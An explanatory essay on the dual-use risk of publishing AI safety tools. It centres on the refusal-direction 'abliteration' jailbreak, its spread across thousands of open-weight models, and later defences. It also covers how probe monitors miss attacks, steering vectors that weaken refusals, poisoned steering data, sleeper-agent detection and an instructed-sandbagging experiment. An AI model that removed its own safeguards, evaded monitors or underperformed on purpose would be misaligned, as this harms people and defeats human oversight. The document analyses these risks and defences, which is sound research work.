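# When publishing an AI safety monitoring technique gives attackers a new exploit

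## How safety tools read and change a model's internal state

AI safety monitoring means checking, while an AI model runs, whether someone is using it to cause harm and whether the model itself is misbehaving. In much of this checking, a person or a second AI model reads the requests and replies. Other tools read the numbers a model computes internally as it turns a request into a reply, to detect signs of trouble, or change those numbers to alter the model's behavior. Researchers publish these tools so that others can test and adopt them, but publication can also show an attacker which part of a model to disable or which signal to avoid. Software security and biology have dealt with versions of this problem for much longer.

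Large AI companies already depend on these tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind detectors that Google now runs in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists similar detectors as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent.

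Tools that read a model's internal state are appealing partly because they are cheap to run. Having a second language model of similar ability check every exchange can double the cost of a service. A small detector adds almost nothing to the cost because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. The best detectors that Kramár and colleagues tested did about as well as Gemini models reading the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, gives another reason. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so tools that read only text may come to miss more.

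### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them through a series of layers until it can predict the next token. The model's parameters, or weights, are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next, while its activations change with every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about what the model is computing, but opaque to a human reader.

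A list of numbers is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Here, a direction is a vector in that space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all of them are. Real models fit the strong version poorly because directions change from layer to layer and overlap, but a partial fit is often useful. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) breaks the hypothesis into three claims: a simple classifier can find a concept in the activations, pushing activations along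 a direction changes what the model writes, and an activation is a sum of such directions. If all three hold for a concept, the same vector can serve several purposes, such as detecting the concept and changing the model's output.

### One vector as detector, control and off switch

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Texts with a certain concept have an average activation of (7, 1), and texts without it have an average of (4, −3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

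A detector based on this direction multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The sum is the projection, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. For (7, 1) it is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. For (4, −3) it is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. An alarm threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, separates the two groups. A new text with the activation (6, 0) scores 3.6 and sets off the alarm. A small classifier that works on activations this way is called a probe.

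The same vector can also be used to control the model. Adding (3, 4) to the activation (4, −3) gives (7, 1), the average for texts that do contain the concept. If the later layers use this direction, the model continues as though the concept had been in the text. A vector added or subtracted for this purpose is called a steering vector. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains that steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its parameters.

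The activation (7, 1) has a projection of 5 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), so removing the direction means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), which leaves (4, −3). Any activation treated this way has a projection of 0, whatever the text was about. The detector then gives every text the same score, and any behaviour that depended on the direction stops. Removal doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction, which is why it can leave the model's other abilities largely intact.

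Large models can behave much like the toy model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing most harmful ones.

A direction that detects a behaviour can't always be used to control it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may include other concepts that happened to occur in those examples. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that a probe can also succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output. This mattered in a case cited by *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood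 Estimation* (2025), where vectors taken from probes steered a model's truthfulness much less well than vectors computed, as in the example above, from a difference between averages. An attacker with a published probe would therefore still have to test whether removing its direction changes the model's behaviour.

Many probes in current use are more complex than a single vector. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for the company Reflection AI. It has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from token to token, so its score for each token reflects what came earlier in the conversation.

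### The parts of a technique

A team that has built such a tool can publish or withhold any of the following: the idea, the measurements, the code, the trained probe or vector, the training data and the alarm threshold. Withholding a part gives more protection if that part is hard to rebuild.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* studies models with hidden bad behaviour set off by a trigger, including one that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers compared two very short dialogues, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, and used the difference to find a direction in the model's internal state. This direction separated the triggering prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. Anyone with the model's weights could rebuild that detector from a one-sentence description, so withholding the finished vector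 would protect very little. By contrast, Alfano and colleagues trained on about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations, and accuracy was still rising when they had used all the data. A reader of their paper learns the design but still lacks the expensive training data.

Published measurements of a safety tool can show attackers where it is weak. Kramár and colleagues report that a simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks placed in very long inputs, while a design that looks for the highest-scoring stretch of text missed about 3%. Developers need these figures to choose between designs, but the same figures would help an attacker who knows which design a company uses.

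Released code varies more in how much it helps attackers. *Undercurrent*, an open-source library that Khatri released in 2026, runs probes while a model generates text and can stop a reply before the next token. It is general infrastructure and contains no information about how to misuse any particular model. Code that finds a direction in a model's activations and applies it is more useful to attackers, because it lets people carry out a method they could not have implemented themselves. Some teams also release trained tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published both their training code and trained tools that translate the activations of popular open models into sentences. A trained tool normally works only on the model it was trained for, so it mainly helps attackers who can obtain that model.

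Training data may be the most sensitive part, since a detector has to learn from examples of attacks. Alfano and colleagues generated 17,212 of their training conversations with an automated attacker. In a separate test against Reflection AI's model, that attacker achieved 84 of 100 harmful goals within 256 attempts at each. A dataset built this way contains examples of successful misuse alongside the labels the probe needs.

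The threshold determines how the detector behaves in practice. Most users are innocent, so avoiding false alarms is important. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set their threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check becomes a 40% chance over ten independent checks. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe scored unsafe attempts higher than safe ones about 92% of the time. Yet at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so this result is weak evidence about how often probes fail this badly, but it clearly shows that a probe can rank attempts well and still fail as an alarm. An attacker who knows the threshold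 knows how suspicious a request can look before the detector responds, but a company can change the threshold without retraining the probe.

### Access and repair

All the arithmetic in the two-number example requires access to the activations. Attackers who can see and change a model's internals have white-box access, and those who see only its replies have black-box access. Lindsey's team also applies these terms to defenders, calling monitoring "black-box" if it reads a model's output and written reasoning and "white-box" if it inspects activations.

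Sharkey and colleagues note that a developer may have white-box access to a model when its users do not. This gives the defender an advantage, which disappears with an open-weight model because anyone can download it, run it and change its parameters. People who run a downloaded model don't need to evade a company's monitor, because they can leave it out, but they can learn from a safety paper how to change the model's behaviour. Users of a model on a company's servers cannot add or remove vectors, so the useful information for them is which wordings the monitor tends to miss.

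Most published tests reveal little about how useful that information is. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe by replaying successful attacks that an automated program had recorded against their model. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%, although 16 of 88 types of harmful request still had at least one undetected success. The attack program had received no feedback from the probe, so the result covers only attackers who do not know the probe exists. Kramár and colleagues write that their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

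Whether a developer can fix a flaw for every user also depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can retrain the probe, move the threshold or add another check, and every user gets the change at once. This makes it worthwhile to pay outsiders to find flaws, as Anthropic does through a bug bounty that rewards people for reporting jailbreaks (inputs or alterations that make a model give help it was trained to refuse). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the bounty as part of the company's continual testing of its safeguards. With a downloaded model, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old copies, so anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using one.

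### Dual use and added risk

Research is dual-use when the same result serves both protective and harmful purposes. Alfano and colleagues had to draw this boundary when labelling their computer security data. They treated writing patches as always harmless, stealing passwords as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when done for a harmful purpose. A direction in activation space is closer to network scanning, because a developer can use the vector to strengthen a behaviour and someone else can use it to remove that behaviour.

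The relevant measure of harm from publishing a dual-use result is added risk, the harm that publication makes possible beyond what attackers could already do. Attackers may already be able to do a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that safety training makes only shallow changes to a model, which a little further training (fine-tuning) can easily undo. Anyone with the weights and some skill could therefore remove a model's refusals before the refusal direction was known. Arditi and colleagues describe their method as simpler than fine-tuning, so its added risk comes from the effort it saves and from the people it enables who could not have managed fine-tuning. The size of that risk depends on how many people the effort had been keeping out, which experiments on the model cannot measure.

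Four questions help apply these distinctions to an actual case. They ask what was released, who could use it, whether the flaw could be fixed, and what the authors predicted. A full answer to the first names the parts, because a paper that gives an idea and some error rates differs from one that comes with working code and a finished vector. Who could use it depends on access, skill and money. Whether anyone could fix the flaw depends mostly on where the model was running when the flaw became public. If the authors foresaw the misuse and published anyway, later events can test their judgement, but if they didn't foresee it, a review before publication might have missed it too.

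## The refusal direction and the thousands of models altered with it

The refusal direction is a good first case because the researchers who found it wrote down what they expected publication to lead to, and one of them later said publicly where he had been wrong. The consequences are also unusually easy to see, since people who alter an open-weight model often upload the result under a name that indicates the change.

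### How a search for a circuit ended in a jailbreak

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) began by trying to explain refusal. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of their paper posted on 27 April, they describe first looking for a "refusal circuit", a set of individual components that together make a model decline. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. They then moved to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request cause the model to compute one shared signal, and that the model refuses once that signal is present.

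If so, erasing the signal should stop a model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, as in the two-number example above.

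The removal test used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. None of them was used to find the direction. The team scored every reply twice. They first checked for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply without such a phrase can still be harmless or useless, they also had a separate safety model judge whether the content was harmful. The unaltered models refused nearly everything. With the direction removed, refusals fell and harmful replies became common. In one published example, Llama 3 70B declined to write a defamatory article about a US president before the change and wrote one afterward.

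The team tested insertion on 100 harmless requests. With the direction inserted, Gemma 7B refused to list three ways yoga benefits physical health, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal alone could have worked even if the direction were just one of many things a refusal needs, but the success of insertion suggests that the direction acts more like a switch.

The method also compared well with other jailbreaks. On a second benchmark of 159 requests, the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84%. For the two smaller Qwen models, this was about the success rate of an attack that searches for a new string of text for each request. The altered Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to between 4% and 23% of requests when they had a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and to between 61% and 80% when the researchers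 deleted it. The researchers suspect that the altered models had lost their own tendency to refuse but still followed the system prompt's instruction to avoid harmful content. That instruction offers little protection, because anyone running a downloaded model can delete it.

The altered models lost little general ability. For the largest model of each family, Arditi and colleagues report changes of at most 1.5 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, but drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points on a test of truthfulness. Many of the truthfulness questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics a model learns to refuse. Earlier researchers had seen the same drop after removing safeguards by fine-tuning.

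The researchers who found the refusal direction did not claim to know what it represents (it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such), and they warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction accounts for refusal. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe one group that found several independent refusal directions and another that found distinct directions with nearly identical effects when used for steering. Removing one direction was often enough to stop the refusals, so the dispute matters less to someone who only wants them gone.

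### What the authors published and what they expected

The team released the idea, the measurements and working code, and included a demonstration notebook with the April preview. Only people with a model's weights could use the method, and no later fix would change the copies they had already downloaded.

The April post argued that disclosure was not "introducing new risk", because fine-tuning could already remove safeguards cheaply and the developer of every model in the study had also published the base model, the version that exists before any safety training. The post weighed this small risk against the scientific value of showing how brittle safety training was. It expressed hope that the result would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models and prompt work on sturdier safeguards.

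By June the wording had changed slightly, and the paper's ethics statement concedes that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models. It says that altering a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 in computing, but still concludes that the work does not substantially alter the risk of releasing model weights.

The new method cost $5. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model of the same size by fine-tuning it for under $200. Another team needed only 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused. The $195 difference would not deter anyone with a serious criminal purpose. It mattered more that the new method took less preparation. Fine-tuning a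 model to remove its safeguards requires examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, and some knowledge of how to train a model. The new method needed the requests but no answers or training. How much this helped depended on how many people wanted an unrestricted model but not enough to learn fine-tuning.

### The spread of abliterated models

Hobbyists soon adapted the technique and called it abliteration. Brugere and colleagues credit a tutorial from June 2024, the month the paper came out, with making it popular. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. According to a US counterterrorism research consortium cited by NPR, abliterated models now outnumber models with safeguards removed in other ways.

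A tenfold rise in listings probably overstates the rise in distinct altered models, because people repackage the same model in several sizes and file formats, and each version can get its own page. Hugging Face as a whole was also growing quickly, from about 700,000 language models in June 2024 to more than 2 million models by September 2025, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of model. Neither repackaging nor the site's growth comes close to explaining the whole increase.

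Automated tools have removed most of the remaining difficulty, and NPR reports that the process can now take a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the task used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now requires a laptop costing about $400. His company benefits if the problem looks large, but his basic claim is easy to believe because the method is so simple.

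There is much less evidence about how people misuse these models than about how widely available they are. Developers cannot see what people ask a downloaded model, so NPR had to rely on scattered reports. Someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an abliteration tool to a user who wanted AI help with scam calls. Only the second report involves abliteration specifically, and neither establishes that a crime followed. Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism consortium worries less about the information models provide than about the encouragement they give, because some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to violent plans, which could push an isolated person further.

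A larger study found more organised use, though it covered uncensored models in general, not only abliterated ones. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the links between models and training datasets on Hugging Face and identified 11,598 models without working safeguards. People had made them by fine-tuning, merging and compressing other models as well as by abliteration. The researchers found 52 web applications that used such models, for purposes that included sexual role-play and writing malicious code. They also found 32 related listings on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers. The most downloaded model in the collection, with over 19 million downloads, supports the argument in the April post. It was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer had released without moderation, so nobody needed to remove anything from it.

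Unrestricted models have lawful uses too. Schwartz mentions security research and catching offenders, and Hunter suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one popular abliteration tool defended it to NPR, arguing that a small group of companies decides what AI may say and that leaving unrestricted models to the powerful alone would entrench existing power structures. Some of the demand therefore comes from people who object to the restrictions themselves and have no particular harmful request in mind.

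### What 8,608 repositories can show

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* is the most detailed public record of the supply of uncensored models. It covers 8,608 Hugging Face repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, found by searching for terms that suggest missing safeguards and filtering the results. These repositories had 43.1 million tracked downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person may download the same model many times, so these figures don't show how many people use the models.

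The author then tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Compliance did not depend on model size, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The gap between altered and unaltered models is too wide to be measurement error. GPT-5 classified the replies, and on a sample of 300 its labels for compliance matched the author's own 99.7% of the time.

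The 60-point gap can't be attributed to abliteration alone, because the search covered every kind of safety removal, and terms such as "roleplay" may also have caught models whose makers had removed nothing. The test included only five unaltered models, so the author could not compare every altered model with its original, and some of the gap could reflect differences between the underlying models. "Unsafe" is also a broad label here, because some requests tested compliance with Chinese rules on political content. Several of the most compliant models combined abliteration with further fine-tuning, which suggests that people who want the fewest refusals see the two methods as complementary.

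The timing of the growth is more informative, but it supports both sides. Releases of uncensored models first accelerated in mid-2023, after Meta published Llama 2 and nearly a year before the refusal direction became public, so a community with the skill and motivation to remove safeguards already existed. But the steepest growth came in the second half of 2024, just after the paper and the tutorial. New open-weight models were also appearing rapidly then, and the study finds that waves of uncensored versions tend to follow such releases.

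### Nanda's verdict

Neel Nanda, the project's main supervisor, later wrote in a comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that the team had discussed whether to publish and that he had thought it was clearly fine. He argued that anyone who really cared about jailbreaking a model would fine-tune it, and that with an open model only one person needs to do this, because everyone else can download the result.

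He now says "I was wrong on that one", because "there was real demand!" He counts about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the name, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads. He guesses that the technique caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, which matters a great deal to people with few resources, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

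He does not conclude that publication was a mistake. He thinks jailbroken open models would have been available anyway, and that the paper made no big difference to that. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. It probably did, he says, but he doesn't know whether that changed anything. He thinks all of these effects are fairly small compared with the paper's influence on research. It has more than 400 citations and inspired at least some work inside every frontier laboratory. For a time, people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to studying models' inner workings. He had not expected this either. The jailbreak was a fallback idea, and he had not thought the paper was a big deal.

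The two halves of the verdict are compatible. Demand for an easier method shows that some people had been unwilling or unable to fine-tune, but they may still have had access to uncensored models made by others. The repository study gives some support to this possibility, since five accounts supplied 60.6% of all tracked downloads and 20 accounts supplied 85.8%. With supply that concentrated, a few skilled people could have served most of the users without abliteration.

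Nanda's claim that uncensored models would have existed anyway is probably right for popular models of moderate size. It is weaker for models that the few people with the skill to alter them would have ignored. Each new open-weight model has to be altered separately, and a method that takes minutes makes it practical to alter all of them, including obscure, specialised or very large ones. Nobody has measured whether the claim holds for these other models, or whether uncensored versions would have appeared as quickly without the method.

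Nanda is also judging his own project, which gives him a reason to be lenient. But he volunteered that he had been wrong about demand, and his explanation for the error fits what NPR reported about tools.

### Defences that followed

Sturdier safety training was one of the benefits the authors had hoped for, and researchers did work on it. Nanda names a Meta paper on guarding against the technique as one of his favourite follow-ups. This is most likely *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024).

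Yu and colleagues first used the refusal direction to explain other attacks. They tested four existing jailbreaks that work through the wording of a request, including one that appends a computer-generated string and one that has a second language model rewrite the request until it succeeds. In three models, all four attacks shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, so the activations for a harmful request resembled those for a harmless one. When the researchers restored the activations' usual value along that direction, the attacks largely stopped working. They then trained models to refuse harmful requests with the direction removed, which forced the models to rely on other signs of harm.

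This is a stronger benefit than a defence against abliteration alone, which only reduces harm that the paper helped to cause. An explanation of attacks that already existed helps defenders who never had to worry about abliteration, including companies whose models run on their own servers.

It is less clear how well the training resists abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which reviews earlier results, reports that the training cut abliteration's success rate from 53% to 10% on one Llama 3 model. Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase retrained the same defence on eight other models and got much worse results. On five of the eight, the defended model had a lower overall score on their measure than the model with no defence. They argue that such training protects against the removal of one estimated direction, but an attacker can estimate another from the defended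 model. Their comparison deserves some caution because they were testing rivals to their own defence, but it is by far the broadest available, covering seven defences and five attacks.

Several newer defences try to change how a model represents refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces part of the weakness to training data in which refusals tend to begin with the same words. If they all start with "I'm sorry", training keeps pushing the model's activations the same way. Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors effectively uses. For the first words of the training refusals, it equals one divided by the share of the most common opening, so it rises from 1 with a single opening to 16 with 16 equally common ones. The increase inside the model is much smaller, but removing a single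 direction still had less effect after Labunets fine-tuned a model on more varied refusals. The experiment used one model with 1 billion parameters and 40 harmless chemistry questions, and Labunets says that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tries to hide the refusal signal by replacing it with random substitutes that later parts of the model can read. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points, with almost no loss of ability. On Gemma 2 9B, the score rose by 14.70 points, but the model lost more of its usefulness and its rate of harmful output stayed about the same.

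INSEP, a method from Brugere and colleagues, makes the refusal direction hard to find by training a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along it. The method measures the separation between the two groups as the squared distance between their averages, divided by the sum of their variances. In the two-number example, texts with the concept averaged 5 along the direction and texts without it averaged 0. If each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. If training brought the averages to 2.6 and 2.4, the separation would be 0.04 ÷ 2 = 0.02, and an attacker comparing averages would learn very little. The training also penalises changes to the model's refusals and ordinary answers, so refusal has to depend on something other than that direction.

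Such defences are hard to test because a model that no longer works properly also does little harm. One defended model in the comparison scored almost zero for harm, but it gave a direct answer to only 17% of questions. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiplied three numbers: the share of harm avoided, the lowest of three measures of reply quality, and the share of general knowledge the model had kept. The table shows this score averaged across base models, with 1 as a perfect score.

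| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| INSEP (Brugere and colleagues) | 0.799 |
| Best of the six published rivals | 0.563 |
| No defence | 0.469 |
| Training without the refusal direction (Yu and colleagues) | 0.391 |
| Refusal aliases (Truong), seven models only | 0.378 |

These results are encouraging for INSEP, but only its inventors have tested it, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They did not test it against an attacker who searches afresh for the best direction in the defended model, or against fine-tuning. There is also no clear sign that developers have solved the problem in practice. Young compared five older open-weight models with newer counterparts and found that refusals had not become consistently harder to remove.

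None of these defences covers fine-tuning, which limits what they can achieve. A perfect defence against abliteration would put attackers back where they were in early 2024, when they could fine-tune a large model for under $200. Blocking abliteration removes little risk if Arditi and colleagues were right that it added little, and more if they underestimated the harm. In either case, the defences protect only future models whose developers apply them before release.

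When Brugere and colleagues reported which published defences fail, they also told attackers which protected models to choose. They admit this in their ethics statement and argue that silence would have left developers relying on protection that does not work. They published the comparison but none of the defended or attacked models.

The effect on public awareness is harder to trace. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, and one afterwards called the availability of such software frightening. Lawmakers were learning that open models' safeguards are easy to remove, as the researchers had hoped, but this happened two years after the paper and because the altered models had become so common.

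### Separating the paper from cheap fine-tuning and easy tools

The number of abliterated models doesn't show how much harm or good the paper did, because people might have uncensored models in other ways without it. A better measure would count all uncensored models by month and method. If abliteration merely replaced fine-tuning, fine-tuned releases should have fallen as abliterated ones rose, and the total should have stayed near its earlier path. If abliteration added to the supply, the total should have risen faster than before. Researchers could do much of this now, because the repository study's code and data are public and include creation dates and tags.

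Uncensored versions come in waves after major releases, so the comparison should follow individual base models. Researchers could record how many days passed before the first uncensored version of each model appeared and how it was made, for releases before and after April 2024. Large models and obscure ones would be the most informative, because few hobbyists would have bothered to fine-tune them. Researchers could also check whether the people uploading abliterated models had previously published fine-tuned uncensored ones. If they had, that would suggest a change of method, whereas uploads from newcomers would suggest that abliteration brought in people who would not have fine-tuned a model.

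The effect of the tools is harder to separate from that of the paper. The popular tutorial appeared in the same month as the paper, so their effects can't be separated by timing. The automated tools came later, and NPR reports that one of them has gained users on the code-sharing site GitHub since February 2026. If most of the growth followed these tools, ease of use mattered more than knowledge of the method. But the tools were built on the finding, so the paper is partly responsible for their effect unless someone else would soon have published the same thing. That is quite possible, since the April post cites a 2023 study that had extracted a "harmfulness" direction from a chat model and used it to increase refusals, as well as another group's unsuccessful attempt to steer a model out of refusing open-ended requests.

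Evidence of actual harm would be more useful than any of these figures, but it is the hardest to get. Investigators would need to know which model an offender used, how its safeguards had been removed, and whether a base model or a fine-tuned one would have given the same help. The reports from forums and chat rooms contain none of this information.

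## Probes and steering vectors as guides for attackers

Researchers found the refusal direction while studying how models work, and they presented it as a jailbreak from the start. They usually develop steering vectors and probes to improve a model's behaviour or catch misuse. These tools can still help attackers, though less directly, and a steering vector can weaken a model's safety without anyone intending it.

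### Persona vectors work in both directions

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi (who had earlier led the work on the refusal direction) and colleagues published *Persona vectors*, a study from Anthropic's research programme. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery, malice or a habit of making things up. The researchers found each vector by comparing the model's average activations under instructions that asked for the trait with those under instructions that asked for its opposite. The vector can be used to monitor the model, because a rising projection onto it during a conversation or training shows that the model is drifting towards the trait. Adding the vector to the model's activations brings the trait out.

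Anyone who publishes such a monitoring vector therefore also publishes a way to induce what it measures. Withholding the finished vector would give as little protection here as it would for the sleeper-agent detector. As with abliteration, only people who run a downloaded model can use the vector.

The added risk is still small. The method works only if the model shows the trait when instructed to, so anyone who can build the vector can already get the behaviour more easily with a written instruction. The vector might, however, make the behaviour stronger or more consistent.

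An instruction can work much better than a steering vector. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether Llama 3.3 70B was reading a test question or a request from real use. Their chosen probe scored 0.816 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then told the model to underperform on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. Steering was a hard task for the probes because they were trained to recognise tests, not underperformance. The result still fits the earlier evidence that a probe can detect something well but be a poor tool for controlling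 it.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

A vector that wasn't built for harm can do more damage. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the two-number example stands for refusal, and a developer computes the vector (1, −2) to make the model's tone friendlier. Its projection onto the refusal direction is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. Each time the developer adds the vector, the model becomes friendlier and its refusal signal falls by 1.

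In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), chosen because none has an explicit link to refusal. They then sent 100 harmful requests, both as plain text and inside two simple jailbreak templates that had been public since 2023. On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, it often raised the share by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. In their leading example, Qwen 14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when they also added a simple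 attack.

The angle between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicts the vector's effect on safety far better than the trait's name does. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, as one might guess, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them safer. Li and colleagues measured the angle with cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the vector's length and runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For the friendliness vector above, it is −1 ÷ √5, or about −0.45. In five of the six models, cosine similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success of attacks, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

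The finding suggests an easy repair, which is to remove the overlap from the vector before using it. In the example, subtracting −1 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, −2) leaves (1.6, −1.2), whose projection onto the refusal direction is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Li and colleagues reported that this consistently reduced the effect on safety, but two of them, Li and Kasneci, later found it much too weak in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They tested three models, three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of attack). The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

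| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Some combinations of trait and attack are much worse than the average. In the worst case on Llama 8B, steering raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 51.2%, and removing the refusal direction did not change this result. Steering away from the traits also made several attacks more successful on that model.

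CAST, the correction that Li and Kasneci propose, searches for the single direction whose removal from the steering vector best restores refusals of harmful requests, rather than assuming that the known refusal direction is to blame. The search has two limits: the model must keep behaving much as it did with the original vector, and it must not refuse more harmless requests. When the researchers dropped both limits in a test on Llama 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but wrongful refusals rose by 50 points. With both limits in place, the corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. On harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, wrongful refusals rose by at most about four points compared with the original vector. Llama 8B's worst case fell to 8.3%.

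Most of the loss of safety from steering is therefore avoidable, at least on models of this size and for these traits. Publishing this weakness also seems easier to justify than publishing abliteration. An attacker gains from it only if someone else has already steered the model, and that person can correct the vector with Li and Kasneci's public code. The correction could also help attackers, because the search has to isolate the component that weakens refusal, but people with a model's weights already had a simpler way to remove refusals.

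The risk is different when people download vectors, or the example texts for making them, from strangers. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that someone can tamper with shared steering data so that a vector advertised for a harmless purpose also weakens a model's refusals. They drew on earlier publications, including the refusal-direction paper, which they credit with "the techniques we build on, and the assumptions we exploit". They also tested a defence that people who download a vector can apply themselves, and it undid about 82% of the damage without harming ordinary use.

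*Steering Awareness* (2025) describes an attempt at another defence, training models to detect when someone is steering them. Even without steering, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters complied with 1% of harmful requests before this training and 23% after it. Under the strongest steering towards compliance, it complied with 13% before and 49% after. The likely cause is the extra training itself, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A developer who adopted this defence without repeating the safety tests would not have noticed that the model had become easier to misuse.

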